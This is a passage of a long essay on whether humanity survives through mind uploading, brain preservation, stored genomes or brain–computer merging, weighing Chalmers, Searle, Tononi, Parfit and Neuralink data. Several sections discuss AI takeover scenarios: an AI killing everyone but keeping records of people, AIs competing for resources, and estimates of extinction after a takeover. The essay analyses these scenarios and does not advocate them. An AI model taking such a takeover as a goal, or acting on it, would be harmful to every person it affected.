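A mistake in an emulation could be hard to notice, because a brain model can produce the same activity with different settings. An emulated woman might pass every test her family thought of, then react like a different person in a situation nobody had tested.

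### Whether an emulation would be conscious

If engineers overcome these problems and the emulation talks, jokes and worries as the original did, Chalmers thinks it would be conscious. He set out his main argument for this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and used it again in *The Singularity*.

1. Surgeons replace one neuron in a conscious patient with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of her brain carries on as before.
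2. They continue until no neurons remain. Because every chip does what its neuron did, the patient behaves the same throughout, and she says the same things about her experiences.
3. If she is not conscious at the end, her consciousness either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. For it to vanish suddenly, one chip among billions would have to put out a whole mind when the chip before it had made no noticeable difference.
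5. For it to fade, there would have to be a stage at which she looked at a bright red shirt, experienced only a dull pink, and sincerely believed that she was seeing bright red. She would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing.
6. Both possibilities are hard to believe, so she probably stays fully conscious.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. He accepts that the alternatives are logically possible and argues only that they are unlikely in a world like ours.

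The philosopher John Searle described a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As the chips go in, the patient feels her sight failing and tries to tell the doctors that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say that she can see. Chalmers can reply that a new thought, such as "I am going blind", needs something new to happen in the brain, and the chips ensure that nothing new does. This is a good reply to the story, but Searle also has a more general objection.

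In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes. The pipes copy the pattern of neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain and produce the right answers in Chinese, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, a program that copies only the brain's pattern of activity lacks the particular physical powers through which brains produce minds.

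The comparison with rain assumes that consciousness is more like wetness than like arithmetic. A simulated calculator really does add, because adding only requires getting from the inputs to the right output by suitable steps. The comparison shows that simulating something does not always reproduce it, but it does not establish whether consciousness is like wetness or like arithmetic.

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the hardware it runs on. The theory measures consciousness by Φ (phi), which is roughly how much the parts of a physical system constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Neurons affect one another directly through dense loops, but an ordinary computer passes the numbers for billions of neurons through the same few circuits, whose physical connections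 stay the same whatever program it runs. The theory therefore implies that an emulation on such a computer would have almost no consciousness, however accurate it is. Chips wired together as the neurons were could have about as much consciousness as the brain.

If Tononi is right, Chalmers's patient could remain conscious after chips replaced her neurons, but lose consciousness if the same program were moved to a data centre. Many researchers reject the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

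The neuroscientist Anil Seth questions whether the chips in Chalmers's story could exist. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A program is separate from the computer that runs it, but a neuron's function is hard to separate from its physical makeup. For example, some neurons may fire partly to cope with harmful by-products of their own metabolism, and a chip has no such by-products. Seth also thinks our most basic experiences, such as moods and the feeling of having a body, come from the brain's work in keeping that body alive.

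A defender of Chalmers can answer that the chip could calculate what the neuron's metabolism would have done and fire at the same moments. This keeps the first step of the argument but requires a much more detailed model. The two sides would still disagree about whether calculating a metabolism is enough or whether something has to be alive to be conscious. Seth does not claim to have proved that life is necessary, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

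Chalmers has the strongest argument here, because his opponents have to explain how a person could lose her whole inner life without any change in what she thinks or says about it. However, his argument applies to uploads on ordinary computers only if running the same steps in software preserves inner life as well as having the same physical parts does, which Tononi denies.

No test of behaviour will settle whether an emulation is conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that apparently successful emulations would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. But an accurate emulation would say it was conscious even if Searle or Tononi were right that it was not, because it would copy the processes that make people say they are conscious.

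### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious emulation might still be a new person who remembers somebody else's life. Theories of personal identity try to explain what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

On bodily views, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as that organism does. Eric Olson defended such a view in *The Human Animal* (1997). On this view, an upload is somebody else because it contains none of the original organism. Bernard Williams gave some support to bodily views in *The Self and the Future* (1970). If a surgeon told people that he would torture them tomorrow, but would first replace their memories with another person's, most would still be afraid, which suggests that they expect to survive the loss of their memories.

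According to psychological views, survival is a matter of overlapping memories, intentions and character. You may remember little of being five, but you remember being ten, and at ten you remembered being five. Most people would say that if surgeons moved your brain into a different body, you would go with it, which fits these views.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec defined a person as the pattern and process going on in the head and body. He thought the material that carries the process matters no more to the person than the paper matters to a novel. If this is right, a person can exist in several places at once, as a novel can.

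### Two copies and a living original

A hypothetical clinic scans Ruth's brain on Monday without harming her, and she goes home. On Tuesday the clinic starts two emulations of her, A and B, and both remember walking into the clinic the day before. Ruth dies a year later.

A and B cannot both be the same individual as Ruth. If they were, they would be the same individual as each other, but A might learn Portuguese while B learned the cello. On a bodily view, neither copy was ever Ruth, and she is dead. On Moravec's view, she survives in both, but without the last year of her life.

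Many psychological theorists add a rule that a person survives as their closest successor, but doesn't survive if two successors tie. Under this rule, Ruth herself is the closest successor after Monday, so the copies are other people. But suppose the scan had destroyed her brain. If the clinic had started only A, Ruth would have survived as A. If a technician in the next room had also started B, the two would have tied and Ruth would have died, although A's mind and memories would have been exactly the same. It is hard to see how starting B in another room could make that much difference to her.

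In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. In one of his examples, surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, we would say that the man had survived. Parfit asks how a double success could count as a failure. The man cannot be identical to both patients, but Parfit thought his relation to each contains everything that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. He called this relation psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains in which each day's mind has strong links to the next.

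Parfit would tell Ruth that having the copies is about as good as surviving, even if it is neither true nor false that she will be one of them. Many people find this impossible to believe when they picture her last day. Her copies may be happy, but she is still about to stop experiencing anything, and the copies do not know what she has done since Monday. Parfit would answer that she is looking for a deeper fact about whether the future experiences will be hers, and that no such fact exists even in ordinary life, from one day to the next.

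He makes a good case that identity matters less than people think. It is less certain that psychological continuity can replace it, since someone might accept everything he says about splitting and still care most about whether one particular brain keeps working.

### Three ways of uploading

Ruth's clinic does not exist, and Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) reports that nobody can scan a living human brain in enough detail to see individual cells and their connections, or keep a model up to date as the brain changes. Replacing a brain neuron by neuron is even further away. Destructive scanning is the only approach that extends methods that already work on small pieces of brain.

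The table assumes that the emulation is conscious.

| View | Destructive scan, one copy | Copy beside a living original | Neuron-by-neuron replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The person dies | The original lives and the copy is someone else | Doubtful while the rest of the body lives, and death once it is gone |
| Psychological, closest successor | The person survives | The original lives and the copy is someone else | The person survives |
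| Pattern | The person survives | The person lives on as both | The person survives |
| Parfit | About as good as survival | The copy carries on what matters, up to the scan | About as good as survival |

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers gives one argument that a person could survive destructive scanning and one that they could not. The argument against survival starts with a copy made while the original is still alive, which seems to be a different person. Killing the original would not change the copy, so the copy produced by a destructive scan seems to be a different person too.

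On the other side, suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of a man's brain each month. He seems to survive the first month, and each later month is just like it, so he should survive all hundred months. If he does, it is hard to see why he would die if the surgeons did the same work in a day, or even in a second, when it would look much like destructive scanning.

Arguments built from many small steps can lead to false conclusions. Parfit imagined surgeons who replace a man's cells a few at a time until the patient is a copy of Greta Garbo, and few people would say the man has survived. Chalmers's argument for surviving a gradual upload is stronger because the person's mind stays the same throughout and only the material changes. Chalmers says he is reasonably confident he would survive a gradual upload, and he would be happy to have one if the alternative were an ever slower biological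 life. He is much less sure about destructive scanning.

People who might have to choose are therefore in an awkward position, because nobody knows how to carry out the procedure that most theories accept, and bodily theories count the procedure engineers are closest to as death.

### Whether a person needs a body

Another objection is that a brain on its own is not a person. Hunger, hormones and heartbeat affect what people want and how they feel. Even flies tend to choose cooler places when they are hungry than when they are well fed. Sandberg and Bostrom call it an assumption that accurate behaviour requires only the brain and some parts of the body.

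They propose giving the emulation a simulated body in a virtual world or a robotic one in ours. To test the simulated body, they suggest connecting it to a real animal and seeing whether the animal notices. Simple versions of both kinds of body exist. The model worm in the table has 96 virtual muscles, and a robot driven by a model of part of a zebrafish's visual system can hold its place in moving water by sight alone. Neither has anything like a gut or a hormone system, and an upload might need both to feel like itself.

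This reply works if the brain needs a body for the signals the body sends it. People with severe paralysis lose many of those signals and remain themselves, although their brains still receive blood, hormones and oxygen. The reply fails if Seth is right that feeling depends on keeping a real body alive, since a virtual heart that stops can be restarted from a saved file. A new body would not satisfy Olson either, because it would not be the original organism.

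### A society of emulations

Uploads could remember human childhoods, speak human languages and argue about the same things we do. They would not be *Homo sapiens*, but anyone who accepts that each upload is a surviving person has little reason to deny that together they are a human society. The case for calling them one is strongest if they come from every part of the world, control their own minds, and decide for themselves whether to make copies.

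It is weaker for the workforce that Hanson describes, in which nearly everyone is a copy of one of a thousand or fewer people. A thousand people is about one in every eight million alive today. Everyone else, with their languages and skills, would survive only in the memories of the few people employers chose to copy. Even a trillion copies would not add to the variety of people the society started with.

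Editing could make an uploaded mind even less like us. An employer might remove an uploaded worker's homesickness, run the edited copy for a day, and delete it if its output fell. With enough computers, the employer could try thousands of such changes at once. A series of edits might not preserve the person, even if each edit did. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful edit removes 1 percent of what remains of a mind's original memories and character. After 69 edits, less than half would be left, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5. At one edit a week, this would take about sixteen months.

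Biological societies also change, and our beliefs are very different from those of people 10,000 years ago. But each child is still born with much the same needs for affection, play and company, and this pulls every generation back towards a common human nature. Nothing comparable would pull emulations back, because edits pass to every later copy. Emulations would also need a new way to have children, since copying an adult produces another adult with the same past. Raising a child in software would require a model of a brain that grows.

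A law against editing minds without their consent would help, but enforcing it would take an authority that could see what was running on every computer.

### Who could upload, and who would agree

At first, almost nobody could afford to be uploaded. If mapping a mouse brain costs $100 million, a human brain, with about 1,200 times as many neurons, would cost roughly $120 billion at the same price per neuron. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 12 million to reach $10,000 a person. The cost per neuron has fallen only 165-fold in about forty years, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent zebrafish work. An intelligence explosion might bring the price down much faster. Even then, if scanning one brain took a machine a full day, uploading eight billion people within ten years would take about 2.2 million machines running continuously.

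Some people could not upload even if they could afford it. The dead have no working brains to scan, and dementia destroys part of what a scan is meant to save. Babies cannot consent to a procedure that might kill them.

Adults could consent to uploading, but only without knowing whether they would survive it. Earlier uploads could not settle the question, because even a copy that was a new person would remember being the original and would report having survived. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her emulation would be conscious and, if it were, a 60 percent chance that it would be her. She then has a 36 percent chance of surviving a destructive scan. That chance may be well worth taking if she has a month to live, but if she is 30 and healthy, she would be risking fifty years of life when she could wait.

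People can put off uploading only while they can still live ordinary lives. If they could not, as in the earlier choice between death, a cramped shelter and uploading, they might agree to be scanned without expecting to survive it.

Agreeing to be uploaded once does not mean agreeing to be copied ten thousand times. Each copy would remember agreeing to the scan, but the original may never have agreed to a life of tax accounting at a thousand times human speed. The copies would need their own right to refuse, and the earliest ones would need particular protection, because errors in the model might leave them confused or in pain. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan includes emulating large mammals before humans, partly to study safety.

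Suppose that a tenth of humanity uploads and the rest refuse. If the other 7.2 billion keep their land and their rights, the species continues and nobody has lost anything by someone else's choice. If they die because the new civilisation takes the planet for its computers, at most 800 million people have survived, and none have if a person's survival depends on their body. The survivors would also be unrepresentative of humanity. People who believe that they have a soul no scanner can copy, or that their bodies matter to who they are, would mostly have refused to upload, and the traditions that only they kept would be lost.

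## Preserved brains and stored genomes: whether a record counts as survival

An upload can be alive only while a computer runs it. When the computer stops, a file remains from which someone could start it again. Humanity could be reduced to records like this if an AI killed everyone but kept some preserved brains, genomes, and the books and messages people had written. No human would then be alive or running as an upload. Someone might later use a preserved brain to bring back the person it belonged to. A genome could only produce a new person, and texts would allow an imitation of whoever wrote them.

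### Preserving a brain

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation aims to preserve the fine structure of a whole brain. Technicians pump an aldehyde, a chemical related to formaldehyde, through the blood vessels to bind neighbouring proteins together and hold them in place. They then add antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135 °C, at which the fluid inside it sets like glass without forming ice crystals that could tear the cells.

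Preserving a brain with aldehyde keeps the shapes and connections of its cells, and probably the positions of most of their proteins, fats and DNA. It stops all electrical activity and eliminates the differences in charge across cell membranes that this activity depends on. Warming the brain would not restart it, because the aldehyde has locked its molecules together. Someone would have to scan and emulate it, or repair it with technology that doesn't exist.

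The plan can work only if memories survive after brain activity stops completely, and there is good evidence that they do. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients wake with their long-term memories and personality largely intact, as do some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. Short-term memories are probably lost, so a revived person might not remember the last minutes before the procedure. In one experiment, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers froze and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which one of the worm researchers co-wrote, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated this and that a worm's nervous system is far simpler than ours.

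But these patients and worms still had living cells, whereas a fixed brain has none. Cold can also remove dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on neurons where many synapses sit, and the spines return in the same places when the tissue warms. Something other than the spines must have preserved their locations, and a scan that captured only the wiring might miss it.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

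In *What are memories made of?* (PLOS One, 2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists: 33 from a list of specialists in the physical basis of memory, and 279 who had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience. The researchers asked them to imagine that the preservation method had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal, and to say how likely the brain was to "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

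The median answer was 41 percent, but fairly few people gave an answer near it. Most answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so the field looks divided.

Decoding "some" memories is also an easy test, since the route through a maze would count. A further question, about whether someone could build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, came closer to survival. The median answer was 40 percent if researchers had recorded brain activity only in other members of the species, and 62 percent if they had also recorded that animal's own brain cells. A person who wanted to be preserved might therefore benefit from having their brain recorded first, if that ever becomes possible.

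Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the conference group replied. The invitation didn't mention brain preservation, so enthusiasts were less likely to select themselves. The specialists were more doubtful, with a median of 30 percent against 50, but this difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation and so has a stake in the subject. The survey also assumed ideal conditions, which favour the method, because brains are usually preserved after the donor has died, and cells decay once blood stops flowing.

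The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a human emulation would exist by 2125. Without an intelligence explosion, a brain preserved today might have to be stored for a century before anyone could emulate it.

### Growing people from a genome

A genome is much easier to keep than a brain. Scientists at the University of Southampton have written the human genome into a coin-sized crystal, which Smithsonian magazine's *In Case Humans Go Extinct, This Memory Crystal Will Store Our Genome* describes as a manual from which a future species could re-create humans. But a genome doesn't specify a particular person. Identical twins have nearly the same genome, and one can die while the other lives.

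A single genome would also produce only genetically identical people. By a standard measure of genetic variety, 50 unrelated people carry about 99 percent of the variety in their population, though they lack most of its rare variants. Storing enough genomes for a healthy species would be much easier than turning them into people.

Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, proposes a "von Neumann's Ark", a self-repairing AI that would outlast humanity, preserve human history, and could re-create people from leftover DNA. The name recalls Noah's ark and John von Neumann, a mathematician who studied self-replicating machines.

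Such an AI would first have to put the DNA into a working cell. As *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) points out, a fertilised egg also has a complex membrane and machinery that a list of DNA letters doesn't include. The embryo would then need an artificial womb that supplied the right hormones, chemicals and bacteria, and nobody knows whether one could carry a human to term. After birth, a robot would have to replace a mother's warmth, smell and voice.

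Hein and Baxter's *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) examines the same problem for "seedships", which would carry genetic material to another star and raise the first colonists there. Children pick up much of their gut bacteria from other people, so the ship would have to make the bacteria too. Hein and Baxter doubt that we understand human upbringing well enough to know whether androids with good language skills could serve as parents, as some engineers think.

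In one thought experiment, infants grow up without adults. Deaf children in Nicaragua spontaneously created a sign language in the 1970s, which suggests that such infants might invent some culture of their own. However, the Nicaraguan children had families and teachers. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicts that infants without adults would develop abnormally and die out.

An ark with a good library could teach the children human history, but its designers would also choose what they read. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint a religion or a political outlook on them. Parents do this all the time, but most children also meet neighbours who disagree with their parents, whereas the ark's children would meet only other children with the same teachers. They would restore the species, but the ark's designers would have had enormous influence over their values.

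Frozen embryos would avoid the problem of making a cell. Next Nature describes a plan to keep them in bunkers or automated spacecraft until the Earth recovers from a disaster. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), mostly a paper on mathematical logic, contains the conjecture that robots could repair an overheated Earth over several thousand years and then repopulate it from frozen embryos. In 2025, a baby was born from an embryo that had been frozen for about 30 years, so storing embryos for thousands of years would go far beyond anything people have tried.

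### Reconstructing people from texts and data

An AI might also try to reconstruct particular people from their letters, photographs, medical files and recordings. Even a complete record of what someone said would take far less memory than an emulation of their brain. A woman who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years says about 470 million words, which fit in 3 gigabytes. Emulating her brain would need roughly half a million to a million times as much memory, by the estimates given earlier. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of reconstructing her, because an AI could fill in whatever all human brains have in common, although it could not fill in what she never told anyone.

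Suppose an AI studies everything a woman left behind, and thirty yes-or-no questions about her private life remain open. About a billion (2³⁰) different women would fit the evidence. If the AI guessed each answer with 90 percent accuracy, it would have about a 4 percent chance of getting them all right. A few mistakes might not matter, since people misremember their own lives, but for a real person far more than thirty questions would remain open.

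Even if an AI guessed a dead person's memory correctly, the memory itself would not have survived. If a novelist happened to invent a dead stranger's childhood in perfect detail, few people would say the stranger had come back to life. A reconstruction from good records is more closely connected to the original person, because her own words helped to shape it. But it would still be a replica wherever the AI had to guess, and the AI would have to guess nearly everything about most people who have ever lived.

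Texts may preserve values better, but someone has to adopt those values again. For about 1,400 years nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs. Scholars can read them now, and we know a great deal about what ancient Egyptians cared about, but this has not brought their society back.

### Survival across a gap

A patient under deep anaesthesia survives a period without experience, although her brain remains active. In the cold operations described above, even that activity stops. Reser defines mental continuity as an overlap between the brain's activity at one moment and the next, and the cold breaks this overlap. Yet when a patient wakes from such an operation, her family treat her as the same person. If she is the same person, survival does not require uninterrupted brain activity.

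A preserved person and the surgical patient both depend on someone else's decision to end the gap. But the patient's surgeons have promised to wake her, expect to do so within hours, and would face a court if they chose not to. She also keeps her own living brain throughout, whereas the preserved person would depend on a stranger to build something new from a record.

Two equally well-preserved brains might be in storage in 2200. A century later, someone revives one person and throws the other brain away. If only the revived person was surviving in 2200, the only difference between the two at that time was something that had not happened yet. If both were, a person can survive for centuries and then die without ever having another experience.

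It seems better to say that neither was alive in 2200 but both had a chance of living again. They were like the long chess games that players used to adjourn overnight. Nobody was playing during the break, but if the players came back, they continued the same game. Nobody could tell from the position on the board whether they would return.

The chance may be small. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a woman's preserved brain holds enough information, a 50 percent chance that it lasts until someone can emulate it, and a 10 percent chance that its owner then chooses to do so. If there is also a 36 percent chance that the emulation is conscious and is her, as in the earlier example, she has about a 0.7 percent chance of living again:

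0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 0.007

Raising the owner's willingness from 10 to 90 percent would help her more than perfecting any one of the other steps. She could try to arrange this beforehand by leaving money and instructions, but these would be of little use if an AI that ignored human law owned the brain.

A stored genome raises a different question from a preserved brain, because it doesn't preserve a particular person who could be revived. If no one ever uses it, the species loses its chance to return, but no individual loses a chance to live again.

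### Why an AI might keep records of people it killed

An AI would need very few resources to keep records of people. The genomes of all eight billion people would fill about six exabytes without compression, less than a three-hundredth of the raw scan of a single human brain. The brains themselves would fit into a cube about 210 metres on each side. Storing either would take even less concern for people than keeping them alive.

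An AI might preserve human minds without caring about humans at all if, as Soares suggested, aliens would pay for them. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tries to persuade even a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, that preserving humanity is in its own interest. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a society with preserved whole minds could ask them what they thought about future choices, which writing alone does not allow.

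These are mostly reasons to keep a record, and an AI could act on them without ever giving anyone a life. An AI that planned to sell human minds would keep them in storage until it found a buyer. One that wanted an opinion could run an emulation for an hour and then stop it. Someone who hopes to come back therefore needs an AI, or a customer of one, that wants people to live.

Time would also limit what the AI could save. Technicians have to preserve a brain soon after its blood supply stops, so an AI in a hurry would find eight billion brains as hard to collect as eight billion people. It could copy the genomes already in databases much faster, and it would probably have learned from human texts before it took over. Genomes and what the AI learned from texts are therefore the records most likely to remain, though they would be less useful than preserved brains for bringing back anyone who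 had died.

### Whether re-creation would undo extinction

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt sets aside cases in which an AI later simulates or creates humans who "aren't really downstream of currently living humans." People invented from descriptions would clearly fall under this rule. People grown from a stored genome are a harder case because their DNA would come from people alive today. If everyone died in the first year after the takeover and an ark raised children in year 1,000, long past his 300-year limit, he would presumably still count that as extinction.

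Counting this way makes sense because Greenblatt is estimating what a takeover would do to the people alive when it happens, and new people born a thousand years later would not undo those deaths. The commenter who counted re-creation from genetic data and internet archives as preserving "the future of humanity" was asking what could still exist in the long run, so the two could agree on what happened and still describe it differently.

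On the strict biological definition, a successful ark would bring *Homo sapiens* back after extinction rather than prevent the extinction. Frozen embryos are a borderline case, because they contain human cells that could start growing again. Someone who counts them as living members of the species could say that the species never died out. A genome stored in a crystal doesn't support that claim, because it is only a description of DNA.

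Counting an archive as survival could also make people less careful. Nautilus reports an argument by the conservation biologist Claudio Campagna and colleagues that the promise of bringing back extinct animals may speed up further extinctions, and discusses what would follow if an AI could one day synthesise the human genome. Their argument is about animals, and people would probably fight harder for their own lives than for another species. But a developer deciding whether to risk everyone's life might accept the risk more readily if a copy of the human genome were safely in orbit.

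## Merging with machines

Unlike uploading or brain preservation, merging with machines would let people keep their living brains, at least at first. They would connect their brains to AI so closely that brain and AI worked as one mind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that this is probably the best outcome people can hope for. He has since helped found a company that is working on connecting brains to AI.

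### The case for joining the other side

Altman's post takes up an older idea, the singularity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. He expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He thought people would share in this growth through microscopic robots in their blood that linked their brains to computers. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps both dates and expects the link in the 2030s.

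Altman also thinks superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first, and that humans and AI will then fight because both will want to be the dominant species and only one can be. He concludes that people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else." Otherwise, he expects humans to create digital intelligence and then dwindle into a side branch of evolution.

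Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has similar reasons. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he notes that once humans became much cleverer than gorillas and chimpanzees, they pushed them into small corners of the world. GeekWire quotes him as saying that people will either be left behind, like a house cat, or find a way to merge with AI. But Musk mainly worries about speed. In his view, people communicate so slowly that, for a fast AI, talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree", as quoted in Muskwiki, an unofficial digest of his interviews. Altman worries about conflicting aims, which a faster connection would not by itself reconcile.

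### Whether joining would prevent a conflict

Altman says AI probably cannot be stopped, because scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them. But people have held some advances back for a long time. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. Altman ends his post by calling for worldwide coordination, and governments that could coordinate a merge could probably also slow AI.

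He next treats all AIs as one species with the same ambition. An AI that does only what its owners ask may not want to dominate anyone, and AIs with different goals might fight each other as readily as they fight us. However, a conflict doesn't require anyone to want dominance. By Soares's argument about indifference, it is enough for AIs to want the land and energy that people need.

It is much less clear that merging would end the conflict. Humans belong to one species and still fight wars, and people with AI in their heads could do the same. They would also all be vulnerable to any AI that had no human part. A merge protects people only if the human part shapes the AI part's goals. If engineers knew how to give an AI a person's goals, they could probably do it without a brain implant. A supporter could answer that the AI would learn those goals through the connection, since a brain's reactions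 might reveal what someone cares about better than words do, but nobody has shown this. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, also noted that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring humans with them.

Altman uses "merge" loosely enough to include everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thinks the process has already begun, because phones and social media steer what people do and feel. Torres, in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, doubts that befriending a chatbot is a true merge. Such a friendship would also give people little protection. Altman describes becoming addicted to the internet through algorithms that no single person understands, which gives little reason to expect that merging would put people and machines on the same side.

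### What brain implants can do in 2026

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer. To implant Neuralink's device, a surgeon removes a disc of skull and a robot sews threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. When the user tries to move a hand, software works out the intended movement and moves a cursor.

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the company's first patient in January 2024. He uses the implant to play chess and video games and browse the web. In *The Merge*, a magazine article that shares its title with Altman's post, Vance calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg. But the device only reads signals about movement. It doesn't put an AI's thoughts into his head, and it doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

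Fewer than 100 people worldwide had such implants in 2025, according to The Debrief. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Reuters, including seven who had surgery in London in the last three months of 2025. By November the company had more than 30, and US regulators had allowed it to begin a larger trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, according to *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). The company could use the results to apply for permission to sell the implant. Musk had said in 2024 that more than 1,000 implants were achievable in 2026, according to *Neuralink in 2026* (Basenor, 2026).

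Investors are betting on a much bigger market. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025 at a valuation of about $9 billion, and Contrary Research reports that the company plans to explore implants for healthy people who want to enhance themselves. Altman co-founded its rival, Merge Labs. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gives Merge Labs' valuation as roughly $850 million. *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the company wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, without invasive surgery. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, but it has not yet shown that its method can do this.

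### Ten bits a second

Faster implants would help people keep up with AI only if the connection is what slows them down. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that it isn't. They measure how much information people's behaviour carries in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. English text carries only about one bit per letter, because readers can often guess the next letter. A skilled typist who writes two words a second, at five letters a word, therefore produces

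2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

People don't seem to take in information much faster. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder looked at the cube for 5.5 seconds and took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant, and say he could use a telephone instead.

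The calculation for the typist also applies to implants. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a device that lets people type by attempting to move their fingers. The Neuralink figures come from *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an account of Neuralink's claims by the fan site Tesla North.

| Way of producing English text | Words per minute | Bits per second |
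|---|---|---|
| Brown University's typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink user typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 12 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 | 13 |

Neuralink's target would therefore bring a paralysed person close to ordinary speech. That would be a huge gain for the patient, but someone who can already speak would gain almost nothing. Neuralink users control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second. The best of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached only 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*.

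Ten bits is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and up to 45 for reading. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, from another implant maker, gives a much higher number for movement. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions, and the brain chooses new positions 10 times a second, it needs

14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

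This figure is too high because it treats every combination of positions as equally likely at every moment, whereas real joints move smoothly and together. Paradromics is right that many patients want to swing a golf club themselves rather than tell a robot to do it. But even 465 bits a second would leave people communicating far more slowly than machines, since each Nvidia Blackwell chip can exchange about 14 trillion bits a second with its neighbours.

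That comparison is unfair to people, because most of the data passing between chips is raw, and the light-sensing cells in a human eye also handle more than a billion bits a second. It is fairer to measure an AI's writing the way Zheng and Meister measure a typist's. An AI writing 100 words a second would produce 500 bits a second, 50 times as much as the typist, and thousands of copies could write at once.

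More electrodes may not close this gap. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes what a device can record from what its user wants to express. The brain prepares words that a person decides not to say and movements they never make, so the user still has to choose and confirm what to express. A Paradromics benchmark of more than 200 bits a second therefore doesn't mean that anyone could talk at that speed. Jiang also points out that the brain's rhythms are much the same across mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of thousands, perhaps because brains have to match the timing of muscles. Thinking may be hard to speed up for the same reason, though people may have a faster inner stream of thought that nobody has measured.

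AI could save a user time by guessing what she means. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects AI to interpret people's intentions from limited and noisy signals. Suppose an AI drafts a 500-word letter, which contains about 2,500 bits. Typing it would take the user 250 seconds at 10 bits a second, while reading it would take about a minute at 40. Checking the draft instead of typing the letter therefore saves three-quarters of her time. Approving it unread saves nearly all of it, but then the AI has decided what she says.

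### Why competition might remove the biological part

A human-machine hybrid that waits for its human part will lose to a machine that doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI working alone does a job in one second, while a hybrid using the same AI also needs its human part to approve ten decisions at one second each. The hybrid takes 11 seconds. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster, it takes a thousandth of a second alone, but the hybrid still takes just over 10 seconds. The hybrid used to take 11 times as long as the AI and now takes about 10,000 times as long, even though its own AI has improved just as much.

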